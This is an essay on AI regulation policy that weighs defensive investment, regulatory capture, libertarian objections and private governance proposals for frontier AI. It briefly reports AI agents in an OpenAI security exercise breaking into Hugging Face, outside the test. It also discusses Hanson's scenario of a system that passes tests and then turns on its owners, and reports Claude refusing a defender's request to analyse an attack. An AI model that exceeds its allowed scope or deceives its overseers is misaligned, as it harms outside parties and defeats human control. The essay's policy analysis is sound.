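*Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 reply to the economist, also combines defence with light controls. Aschenbrenner writes that during Covid, one loud group wanted to lock down forever and another wanted to let the virus spread. In his view, a better policy was to produce vaccines as fast as possible, with masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. He thinks the AI debate has the same two groups, one that wants to shut everything down and another that just wants to go ahead.

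For AI, the vaccine would be a way to make very capable systems reliably follow their operators' commands. Aschenbrenner calls the existing research effort embarrassingly small and proposes spending billions of dollars on it, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. The equivalent of masks would be independent audits. Developers would promise in advance not to release a model if auditors found that it could do catastrophic damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and it failed their safety checks.

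He wanted this to be voluntary at first, because he distrusted the officials who would have written the rules. But he thought the government might adopt the auditing system if one laboratory refused to take part. He opposed the six-month pause, partly because a country can slow down only so many times before its rivals catch up. He could support a pause after a disaster comparable to the attacks of 11 September 2001, or after credible evidence that one was imminent.

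The comparison with Covid shows that spending on a solution can reduce the need for restrictions, but it is weaker as a forecast for AI. Vaccine makers could give half of their volunteers a placebo and compare how many in each group fell ill, whereas nobody has an equally clear test of whether a superhuman system will keep obeying people. Warp Speed was also a government programme that promised companies large purchases, while Aschenbrenner suggested that private money could pay for most of the work on AI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 per cent over twenty years, which he still found frighteningly high, but he was optimistic because he thought people could solve the problem if they tried seriously.

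### What cleaner air could do

Buterin's biological defences are easier to assess, although he gives no costs or measurements of how much disease they would prevent. His 2025 essay includes a story set in 2042 about a virus that could have been five times worse than Covid. Air filters slow its spread, and 60 per cent of people wear masks when a pocket device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The virus is gone within two months.

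An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. In a room where the air mixes well, tripling the supply of clean air cuts the amount of virus in the air by up to two-thirds. Suppose half of all infections happen in public buildings, filters stop 60 per cent of those, and the people who mask and stay at home infect nobody.

| Defences | Virus that one person would pass to 3 others | Virus that one person would pass to 15 others |
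|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15 |
| 60 per cent of people mask and isolate | 1.2 | 6 |
| The same, with filters in public buildings | 0.84 | 4.2 |
| The same, with perfect filters in public buildings | 0.6 | 3 |

The filters turn a growing epidemic of the less contagious virus into a shrinking one. The other virus is about as contagious as measles, and even perfect filters cannot make its epidemic shrink because people still infect each other at home. Filters would still give doctors more time to make a vaccine. These results rest on generous assumptions, since masks leak and a filter does little for a person sitting beside someone who is coughing.

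The cost could still be easy to justify. If clean air cost $100 per person a year, which is a guess, the United States would pay about $34 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, preventing 3,400 deaths a year would justify that expense, and influenza alone usually kills well over 10,000 Americans a year. So filters might be worth buying even if nobody ever released an engineered virus, whereas banning a technology that turned out to be safe would have no such side benefit.

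### Who pays for the defences

Clean air may be a good bargain, but landlords don't provide it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, Nielsen (2024) explains why markets supply safety well in some cases and badly in others. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year. Airlines stopped buying them, and other manufacturers studied the crashes and built safer aircraft. The danger was immediate and obvious to customers, so companies had to remove it to win their business.

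Refrigerators show both the success and the failure. The early ones used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were much safer for owners, but they damaged the ozone layer, which no customer would notice. Scientists took decades to understand the damage, and governments then had to agree on a treaty to end it. It also helped that Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had spent more than ten years looking for substitutes and could expect to profit from the change.

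Clean air is more like the ozone layer than the Comet, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Suppose a filter costs an employer $100 per worker and saves it $60 in sick days, while the workers' families and neighbours gain another $80 from catching fewer infections. The filter is worth $140 in total, but the employer loses $40 by buying it. The problem is worse for defences against engineered pathogens, because most of their value goes to strangers in an emergency that may never come.

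A government could solve this by requiring filters in the building code, but that is also regulation. It would apply to every office, school and restaurant, while Hammond's testing rule for frontier models would apply to a handful of companies. Subsidies would avoid a mandate but require taxes. Someone who prefers defences because they dislike regulation should therefore check how much regulation those defences need.

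Buterin hopes to pay for shared defences with less central control. Balvi, a fund he supports, has paid for research on far-UVC, air quality and vaccines. Its money came from a windfall in Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, which others could not easily repeat. He also promotes quadratic funding, in which a central pool adds to small donations. In the simplest version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. It would receive $10,000 if a hundred people gave $1 each, but only $100 if one person gave $100.

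The formula rewards projects that many people value, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest in which useful but obscure work gets nothing. The formula also determines only how to divide the pool, so someone still has to provide the money.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer defence for a different reason. They expect AI to change society slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades.

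*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of a method from its diffusion, or spread through ordinary life. Narayanan gives an example in slides with the same title. Researchers develop a language model, a company turns it into a code editor, and individuals use the editor to make simple apps. People adapt only later to a world where software can fit each user's needs. A better model doesn't immediately speed up the later steps, and a model's high test score doesn't show that a product built on it is useful.

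*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, concedes that the view it criticises is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that this is the wrong question, and that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

Slow diffusion gives defenders less time than it seems to. A criminal needs only one working copy of an AI system, even if most of the economy hasn't adopted AI. The hospital he attacks has to approve, buy and install its protective software through the same slow process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and that difference in speed would help the attacker.

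To deal with catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whoever has the technology. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can have the technology. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they think nobody has a sound basis, of the kind insurers have for fires, for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they distrust policies that depend on such estimates. Some of the measures they favour would help however AI develops, but others would be of little use if people lost control of it.

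Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, still argues for resilience. It calls nonproliferation brittle because the protection depends on a single chokepoint and is lost once a model leaks or a rival builds an equivalent. Downes, summarising the essay, quotes three further objections to extraordinary measures: they restrict people because of harms nobody has demonstrated, limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of government.

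The first two objections are forms of the usual presumption against regulation, and they have less force when waiting for a demonstration of harm could mean waiting for a pandemic. The third applies to an emergency decree but not to a testing law that a legislature has debated and passed.

Many separate defences work better against some kinds of attack than others. If air filters protect most buildings, a virus may fail to spread, which also protects people in buildings without filters. A hacker, however, can look for the weakest target. If 95 per cent of 1,000 hospitals repair a software flaw, the hacker can still attack the other 50.

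In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were also more worried that resilience might not happen at all. It needs investment from far more people than nonproliferation does, and governments find it easier to justify rules for a few AI companies than to improve policy across society. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments don't invest heavily, events may force them to adopt measures such as nonproliferation, which the two consider more burdensome and less effective. This concession means that whether an exception becomes necessary depends partly on whether governments pay for resilience, which they have so far been reluctant to do.

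### How long a restriction would still be needed

Defenders usually need time with new tools before attackers get them. Tripathi recounts in *Securing Businesses in the Post-Mythos World* that when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, it also announced Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and several large technology companies would use the model to help secure the world's most critical software. A tool that finds security flaws favours whoever has it first, whether attacker or defender, and defenders had Mythos first only because Anthropic restricted it.

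Anthropic did this voluntarily, so the case doesn't prove that a government must step in. But suppose the repairs take eighteen months and a rival company releases an equally capable model after nine. Attackers would then have nine months to exploit the remaining flaws. To prevent that, a government would have to delay the rival, or the defenders would have to finish in half the time. Spending on defence can shorten the restriction, and no law is necessary if the repairs finish before any rival catches up.

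Some attacks may have no adequate defence. Nielsen calls these "dominant recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe that remain extremely hard to stop whatever else people have invented. He offers self-copying machines as a plausible example. He also describes how researchers accidentally made mousepox far deadlier. Later work made it lethal even to vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could do the same to smallpox.

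Filters and masks may still stop a virus that defeats a vaccine, so general defences are useful in case specific ones fail. Nielsen doubts that there would be any such backup against the worst recipes, and thinks the only protection may be to suppress the research that leads to them. If so, better defences wouldn't shorten the exception to deregulation for that research.

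## The case against exceptions

Someone can agree that a technology might be too dangerous to leave unregulated and still oppose an exception for AI. They may think nobody has shown AI to be that dangerous, or that legislators can't write one narrow rule without writing many others. They may expect the largest companies to turn the rule to their advantage, or fear a government strong enough to control AI more than they fear AI. People who favour regulation in general have the opposite complaint, that an exception for catastrophes leaves most of AI's harms unregulated.

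### Speculative dangers and real benefits

Marc Andreessen made the best-known case against restricting AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in 2023 by a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He begins by arguing that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, from staying healthy to earning a living, and that human intelligence produced science, medicine and law. Because AI can add to that intelligence, he thinks slowing it down would do real harm.

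Andreessen says that important new technologies regularly set off a moral panic, though he admits that a panic can form around a real problem. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argues that evolution made animals fight to survive, but AI is a computer program that has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He asks those who disagree to offer a testable hypothesis and to say what would show they were wrong and how anyone would know the danger was close.

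Those are good questions, because people who can't say what evidence would change their minds may keep supporting a control for ever. His claim about goals is weaker. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without wanting anything. The risk depends on whether an AI system takes steps towards a harmful result that nobody asked for, and researchers can test that. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security exercise broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers. Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) compares this to a crash-test dummy going through a windscreen, which it treats as a reason to redesign the seat belt, not to outlaw cars. But Hugging Face was another company, outside the test. The break-in is some evidence that AI systems can escape their makers' control, though it comes nowhere near showing that they will kill everyone.

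In *AI Risk Again* (2023), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects that within a few centuries AI will probably make the world economy double every few months instead of every fifteen years. But he doubts that a single AI project could overpower everyone else. For that to happen, a small company would have to discover one extremely powerful innovation, keep it secret from competitors, and quickly grow stronger than the rest of the world combined. Its system, after behaving well in every test, would also have to turn against its owners before they noticed anything wrong.

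Hanson thinks each part of this story is unlikely. *Linkpost What are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023* quotes him calling three things rare: very sudden advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a 1 in 10 chance and they were independent, all three would occur together once in 1,000 cases. A commenter there replies that the first two are probably correlated, because a system able to improve itself would also advance suddenly. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would be 1 in 100.

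Hanson expects that if many AI systems compete, people will control them about as well as they control large organisations now. Managers already take something for themselves at the owners' expense, and he thinks AI systems could take two to four times as much and still leave people rich. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that when a system misbehaves, the harm falls mostly on its makers and customers, so they have good reason to test it. Where more of the harm would fall on outsiders, he would extend liability and perhaps make insurance compulsory. This is itself a form of control, but no insurer could pay for the largest disasters, so it is enough only if he is right that disasters will stay small.

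Hanson also advises waiting. People in 1500 could have done little to prepare for twentieth-century weapons, and he would rather work on controlling AI once there are "concrete serious control problems to manage". In 2023 he could add that chatbots were very unlike the systems people feared, which would carry out plans and hide their intentions. That point is much weaker now, because the Hugging Face break-in was a concrete control problem. By Hanson's own standard it may be time to do more, although he could still say that companies, not officials, should do it.

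*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* attributes most fear of AI to fear of future change. Hanson says that cultures change about as fast as technology does, and he expects technological change to become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. He therefore thinks people's descendants will have values that seem alien to them, with or without AI. He says people usually accept such change because they don't see it coming, but vote against it when they do, as the public did with nuclear energy fifty years ago. He fears that they will stop AI, then the next big change, until progress ends.

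A reader objected that Hanson passes over an important difference between the two cases, since all humans die in the AI story. Hanson replied that if culture changed that fast, nobody can be sure human descendants would spare their elders either. He also regards intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and is willing to see them replace biological humans. People who don't share that view have much less reason to accept the risk.

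In a discussion of Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Matthew Barnett estimates how many deaths a delay in AI could cause. About 0.7 per cent of people die each year, so if AI could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year pause would lead to about 56 million deaths. For the benefits to outweigh this harm for people alive today, the pause would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by at least 0.7 percentage points. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a pause just before AI reached human level would lower that chance by more than ten points. Barnett doubts this because he puts the total risk at not much more than 10 per cent, but he finds a reduction of 0.7 points plausible. His main doubt is whether safety researchers would achieve much during the pause.

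### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody can predict the effects of a change as large as AI. He doesn't claim that AI is safe. When printing began, nobody foresaw the scientific revolution or the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet anyone replaying history would keep the printing press. He thinks people who argue about the distant future argue themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a complicated society adapts. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

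Cowen adds that people can't choose to keep things as they are. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and fairly slow technological change, and he expected the slow change to end soon and perhaps the dominance too. He argues that AI at least has benefits, including help against other existential risks, while waiting might let China take the lead. He has helped pay for alignment research, but he thinks people who fear AI are too willing to give the state more power because of an uncertain risk (*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, 2023).

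Scott Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine". He considered three ways to repair the argument:

1. Hardly anything kills off humanity, so AI probably won't. Alexander replies that this depends on what one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.
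2. There are a hundred possible futures and extinction is only one of them, so its chance is 1 per cent. Suppose astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching. Someone could list dozens of harmless reasons for the visit, but making the list longer wouldn't make anyone safer.
3. Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so the chance is zero. Alexander says doctors made this mistake early in the Covid pandemic, when they took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason not to worry about it.

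Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent. He also said that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. That rule is as weak as the reasoning he attacks, because extinction, utopia and nothing much happening can't each have a 50 per cent chance. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential Risk* makes the better argument that real uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. It therefore counts against both Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster and others' confidence in safety, but it leaves a substantial chance of disaster.

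Cowen's claim that things can't stay as they are is harder to dismiss. It is a good argument against never building AI, but a country that tests its models before releasing them is still building it.

### Whether politics can handle an exception

In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why Cowen and Andreessen, both of whom he respects, were defending AI with arguments he found strangely poor. He guessed that they believe public debate can't handle nuance. In this view, a society can only loosen or tighten restrictions on everyone at once, so builders, energy companies and AI developers all gain or lose the freedom to act without permission together. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone is in effect telling the public that progress is bad, and so makes it harder to build houses too.

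The best policy would be more freedom in most fields and a careful exception for anything that might cause extinction. But people who believe in the dial expect that attempting this would strengthen restrictions in other fields, and that the new AI rules would protect established companies and hamper useful products without reducing the danger. They therefore have reason to praise progress in public, using weak arguments if those persuade, and to raise any worries privately with officials.

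Mowshowitz's example is Covid. Governments could have weighed the benefits and drawbacks of each measure, but the two sides mostly fought over the overall level of restriction, with one demanding more and the other a return to normal. He thinks the debate had some nuance, though. People gradually learned to worry less about surfaces and outdoor meetings and more about singing indoors, because some of them kept supporting the sensible measures and opposing the silly ones.

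A US Senate hearing in May 2023 gives the theory some support. Tabarrok recounts that Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's 2015 warning about human extinction, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Tabarrok concludes that the senators learned only that fear of AI could help their pet projects. Andreessen expects people to use rules about what AI may say in the same way, because he watched governments and activists press social networks to remove more and more content.

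But American legislators have made narrow exceptions before. In 1978 Congress passed a law that ended federal control of airline fares and routes but left the safety rules for aircraft in place.

Mowshowitz himself thinks the dial is partly real. If he controlled it, he would turn it up nearly all the way, even though this would also speed up AI. He argues that a more prosperous and less quarrelsome society would make better decisions about AI, and that people with a future to look forward to would sacrifice more to protect it. He still wants an exception for extinction risks, because only carefully designed measures have much chance of preventing extinction, and nobody will find them in a debate where each side uses any argument that helps. He proposes that people worried about AI campaign harder for housing, energy and medicine, and that in return believers in the dial stop making bad arguments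 about extinction and perhaps support private work on safety.

The theory can also be self-fulfilling. If everyone who understands the difference between regulating housing and regulating engineered viruses refuses to explain it in public, voters will have little chance to learn it.

### Regulation that helps the regulated

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually obtains regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A government can give companies things they can't easily get in a free market, such as subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors.

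Industries tend to win fights over regulation because each company has much more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule lets five companies charge 100 million customers an extra $5 a year. Each company gains $100 million a year and can afford excellent lobbyists, while no customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $5. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes until Congress deregulated them. In 40 years the board never approved a new major airline, as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out.

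In September 2026, critics used this theory against the AI companies that were asking for a slowdown. Dario Amodei had proposed that the leading companies coordinate their pace and give outside evaluators desks in their offices. David Sacks accused them of trying to form a cartel. He also said that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

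The critics' main economic argument is that an audit costs about as much for a small company as for a large one. A $20 million audit would hardly affect OpenAI, but it would put a start-up with $10 million out of business. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does, and Townhall notes that Amodei left it out of his essay. The Times Leader editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* suggests that regulation might even protect the companies from lawsuits. In December, Axios reported that the companies were again begging for limits, and Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) added that perhaps they just wanted to block new competitors.

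Andreessen had made a similar argument in 2023 with the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited by selling it illegally. He thinks that sincere campaigners for AI safety are the Baptists, that companies hoping regulation will protect them from competitors are the bootleggers, and that the bootleggers usually win. But he invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in avoiding regulation, and by his own reasoning its opponents include bootleggers too.

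Much of the AI industry has tried to weaken regulation. The Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund whose supporters include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, helped weaken AI laws in California and New York. Anthropic backed California's law, but no AI company has fully supported any of the other major proposals. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole wants rules to keep competitors out. Stigler's reasoning about concentrated interests still applies, because a few rich companies can use the same influence to block a rule.

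A threshold would also protect most start-ups, since they can't spend $100 million training a model and a rule that applies only above that level wouldn't affect them directly. Townhall names Meta as the rival with most to lose, because its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. But Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025 and could easily pay for audits. A ban on releasing open models would hurt it much more, along with start-ups that build on them. Whether such a ban would be a favour to Anthropic or a reasonable precaution depends on how dangerous the models are.

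Capture is therefore a reason to look closely at who writes a rule and who chooses the evaluators. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. Kokotajlo has described capture as the most likely outcome of regulating AI. He thinks a complete pause would be harder to corrupt than a detailed system of tests, which is a problem for people who prefer tests because they restrict less. His minimum proposal is that companies must tell the public what their internal systems can do. This would restrict companies much less than a pause and would also leave fairly little to bargain over.

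### A government strong enough to enforce it

A weak control may restrain only the people who obey it. According to Townhall, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's model Claude to analyse an attack on its systems, but Claude refused, so the defenders used a Chinese model instead. Anthropic's own safeguards, not a law, caused the refusal, but a badly written law could have the same effect.

Controls strong enough to bind everyone might be worse than the danger itself. Andreessen points out that AI consists of mathematics and code, which are far easier to copy than plutonium is to obtain. He thinks stopping its spread might require a world government that monitored every computer, which would leave no free society to protect.

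Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir, accepted in a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI carry serious risks. But his main warning is that people who talk constantly about such risks end up proposing one world government, which would stop technological progress and might never end. Thiel, who is a Christian, compares this government to the Antichrist, a tyrant who in his reading takes power by promising peace and safety. Douthat asked whether such a ruler would find Palantir's products very useful.

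Governments could also make AI more dangerous without becoming tyrannical. Tabarrok argues that politicians care about the next election and their own citizens, while most of the people who would lose from human extinction live abroad or in the future. Politicians also want powerful weapons. He therefore expects them to restrict companies but exempt armies, as they did when they strictly regulated nuclear power but raced to build nuclear bombs. Regulation might slow AI overall but shift more of the work towards its most dangerous uses.

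A commenter replied that Tabarrok was leaving the risk of extinction to companies that care only about next quarter's profits. Tabarrok answered that owners look further ahead than politicians, just as a farmer about to retire won't exhaust his soil because that would lower the farm's sale price. This reasoning holds for damage to the farm itself, but a company's price doesn't reflect harm to outsiders that the company will never have to pay for. An exception for catastrophes is meant to prevent that kind of harm.

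In the same discussion, Kokotajlo says that supporters of AI regulation know it often goes wrong, but believe that having none would be worse. He compares regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thinks the answer depends on how likely disaster is. Controls strict enough to satisfy someone who puts the risk above 80 per cent might cause a catastrophe themselves, either by creating a tyranny or by leaving AI development to governments, which would build it less safely than companies.

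Suppose that a world authority would halve the risk of extinction but add a 10 per cent risk of permanent tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of extinction is 80 per cent, the authority lowers the total risk to about 50 per cent. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, the authority raises the total to about 15 per cent. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can therefore reject a world authority and still support lighter controls.

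Fear of tyranny can also be a reason for controls. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, thinks advanced AI makes such rule more likely. He supports a pause partly because it would give people more time to prevent that.

There are options between useless controls and a world government. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for decades through treaties, inspections and threats. AI is harder to contain, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Thiel's warning is a serious objection to the surveillance of everyone that Bostrom describes, and to a worldwide moratorium that governments would enforce with airstrikes. It is a weak objection to a law that makes ten companies publish their test results. Such a law wouldn't stop China, but it could help people find out how dangerous AI is.

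### Harms that a catastrophe law would leave out

People who favour regulation in general object to the presumption itself. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at the Peking University School of Transnational Law, criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the belief that each extra month of speed in the AI race does more for national security than any safety rule could, so a country should win first and write the rules later. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, says that it depends on three false assumptions:

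1. A lead in AI will last. He answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months.
2. Rules slow companies down. He cites a US government trial of guidelines for managing AI risk, in which 67 per cent of participants said the guidelines streamlined their work. He also cites a study of financial companies in "regulatory sandboxes", where officials supervise trials of new products, which found a 15 per cent increase in funding.
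3. Winning the race makes a country safer. He thinks that deregulation exposes every country to hacking and false information now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control.

His first answer is the strongest, since a lead of a few months doesn't justify much danger. But if AI spreads that quickly, a safety rule in one country can't contain it for long either. His evidence on innovation is weaker, because companies that volunteer to try guidelines are more likely than others to find them useful, and sandboxes often attract companies by relaxing the normal rules.

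Abiri also describes how companies use the race with China in their lobbying. In 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from 781 state AI bills and offered voluntary cooperation on national security in return. Abiri's argument is a good reply to the claim that competition with China justifies deregulating AI, but many people oppose regulation for other reasons, such as that it delays drugs or prevents housing, which the argument doesn't address.

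The hacking and false information that Abiri worries about now would mostly fall outside a law limited to catastrophes. How much a law should cover is now a practical dispute in Congress. Brad Carson co-founded Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation with Anthropic's backing. According to the Hindustan Times, he thinks supporters of regulation may have to compromise on whether bills cover only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots.

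There are good reasons to put protections for children and protections against disasters in the same law. Children are using chatbots now, and many voters will care more about that than about a disaster that may never happen. Legislators who guarded against engineered viruses and ignored children might also seem to have their priorities wrong. But every added subject gives more companies a reason to oppose the whole bill.

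Supporters of deregulation can accept part of the demand to protect children from chatbots without abandoning their default. They can support liability where a family knows which company hurt their child and the company can pay. A rule about how every chatbot must treat children restricts companies before any harm occurs, so it needs a stronger justification. One possible justification is that parents may be unable to prove that a chatbot caused a child's breakdown, in which case lawsuits would give companies too little reason to be careful. The same problem arises with a virus that nobody can trace.

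Lawmakers must also decide what counts as a catastrophe. One House bill would let the Commerce Department suspend models that pose an imminent "catastrophic" risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. A company worth $800 billion could easily pay $1 billion, so the argument that nobody could pay for the harm doesn't justify a threshold this low. The threshold might be justified as a way to act on early warnings, but it would apply a law meant for catastrophes to many fairly ordinary accidents.

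Hammond replies to people who want broader laws that rules about uses apply much more widely than rules for a few developers. Yet some of the strongest opponents of AI regulation prefer rules about uses. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #132 Part 2* that a16z wants the government to regulate uses, while people worried about catastrophe warn against doing so. Andreessen has said that if someone discovers a new harmful use of AI, the government can simply ban that use.

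A series of rules on particular uses of AI can become expensive, even if each rule is narrow. If a million employers each had to spend $2,000 to have an AI hiring tool checked, the total cost would be $2 billion. If ten developers each had to spend $20 million testing their most capable models, the total would be $200 million. Someone who wants the least regulation should prefer the rule for developers, unless the tests would delay models worth more than the $1.8 billion saved.

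But Hammond's rule can't do everything the other side wants. A company can build a chatbot companion for lonely teenagers on a small, cheap model, and the danger then comes from how the company designs and sells the chatbot. A threshold of $100 million in training costs would not cover that product.

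## Whether refusing rules keeps the state out: the United States in 2025 and 2026

Many opponents of AI regulation fear the state more than they fear AI, so they oppose any rule that would give officials power over AI companies. Dean Ball shares that fear but draws the opposite conclusion. In his Hyperdimensional essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he argues that American security agencies will never ignore a model that someone could use as a weapon for or against the United States. If he is right, the state will intervene even if legislators refuse to write rules, and no law made for the purpose will limit what it may do.

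Ball supports controls partly because he expects officials to "go nuts" once they realise what frontier AI can do, and to try to keep it for themselves and a few people they approve of. He thinks this may be his most important reason. A government that monopolised advanced AI would have an unprecedented means of tyranny. Everyone else would also lose the scientific discoveries and economic growth that Ball expects AI to bring.

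He says that most libertarians who share this fear have responded by denying that AI could cause a catastrophe, which gains them a little time at best. He wants them instead to decide now what the state may do about catastrophic risks, and to define it narrowly. He adopts the goal of Tyler Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that would make AI somewhat safer and give governments some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much.

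Ball predicts that officials will intervene whether or not there are rules, and recommends that people who distrust officials write the rules early. Someone could accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation, because officials who act without a law might also ignore the limits a law sets.

### Private regulators between the state and the companies

Ball set out his own design in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A legislature would create a commission to license private organisations as regulators. Each organisation would publish safety and security standards and conduct yearly audits of the AI developers that had chosen to join it.

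Joining would be voluntary. A developer that met the standards would get a safe harbour, meaning nobody could sue it for injuries or damage its customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's security exercise.

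Ball wants to protect companies from lawsuits as a way to make them safer. His reason is that AI will be a foundation for nearly everything else, like electricity or the telephone, and nobody can sue a telephone company over a swindler's call. He imagines a world of apes with American courts, where one ape discovers a spring whose water gives human intelligence to whoever drinks it, and starts selling the water. If she had to pay for everything anyone did with that intelligence, she would soon stop selling the water.

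He also thinks courts are a poor place to develop safety standards. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first ones, in whatever order the cases reached them. Victims get only about half of the money from American injury lawsuits, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. The federal programme for people injured by vaccines pays about 85 per cent of its money to victims.

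Companies that can choose their regulator might all choose the most lenient one. Ball would discourage this by letting the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove the protection from every company that regulator had certified. If two companies used the same lax regulator and one caused a disaster, the other could then face lawsuits over harm done by its own customers. Each company would therefore have a reason to avoid lax regulators. But the commission might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, especially if one regulator had certified most of the industry.

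The private regulators would also need experts, many of whom would come from AI companies and might own shares in them. Ball suggests making these experts sell their shares, or limiting the proportion of staff who have recently worked in the industry.

Ball's bargain would remove some useful deterrence. If a customer carried out a cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage, a company worth $800 billion could pay for all of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the company a strong reason to prevent the attack. Under the full safe harbour, it would owe nothing. Ball mentions a version that protects companies only when the damage is below $500 million. That version keeps companies liable for larger harms they could still afford to cover, but it gives them less reason to join.

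His main safeguard against the state is the commission's limited power. It could license, investigate and close private regulators, but it couldn't make general rules or decide whether a company may release a model. But the design leaves other parts of the government with the powers they already have.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A law for frontier AI must also define whom it covers. Before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover the largest developers, not particular models or uses. They agreed with Samuel Hammond that rules about uses can be more burdensome than rules for developers, but they rejected the compute threshold he had recommended as a temporary measure.

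Their main example is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced models that reasoned about a question before answering it. These models did better when they had more time to think, a gain that training compute doesn't measure. The small version, o1-mini, was better than many leading models at mathematics and programming, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

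A model's training compute is also hard to measure. Training often fails partway and restarts from a saved copy, and developers also use one model to write training data for another. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the wasted work and the compute used to write the data. If models begin to learn continuously after release, all the compute that customers use might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could design their training to stay just below the limit.

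Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. In the United States that would mean five to ten companies. Officials could then examine everything risky a company does, including how it uses models it hasn't released, how it protects its technical secrets, and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

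The requirements could be light. In a Hyperdimensional essay, apparently from late 2024, Ball asked only that the largest companies publish and follow a plan for managing risks as their models improve and a description of how they want their models to behave. Officials wouldn't need to approve either document, but the law would protect employees who reported violations. Ball thought at the time that nobody knew enough about catastrophic AI risks to justify stricter controls on models.

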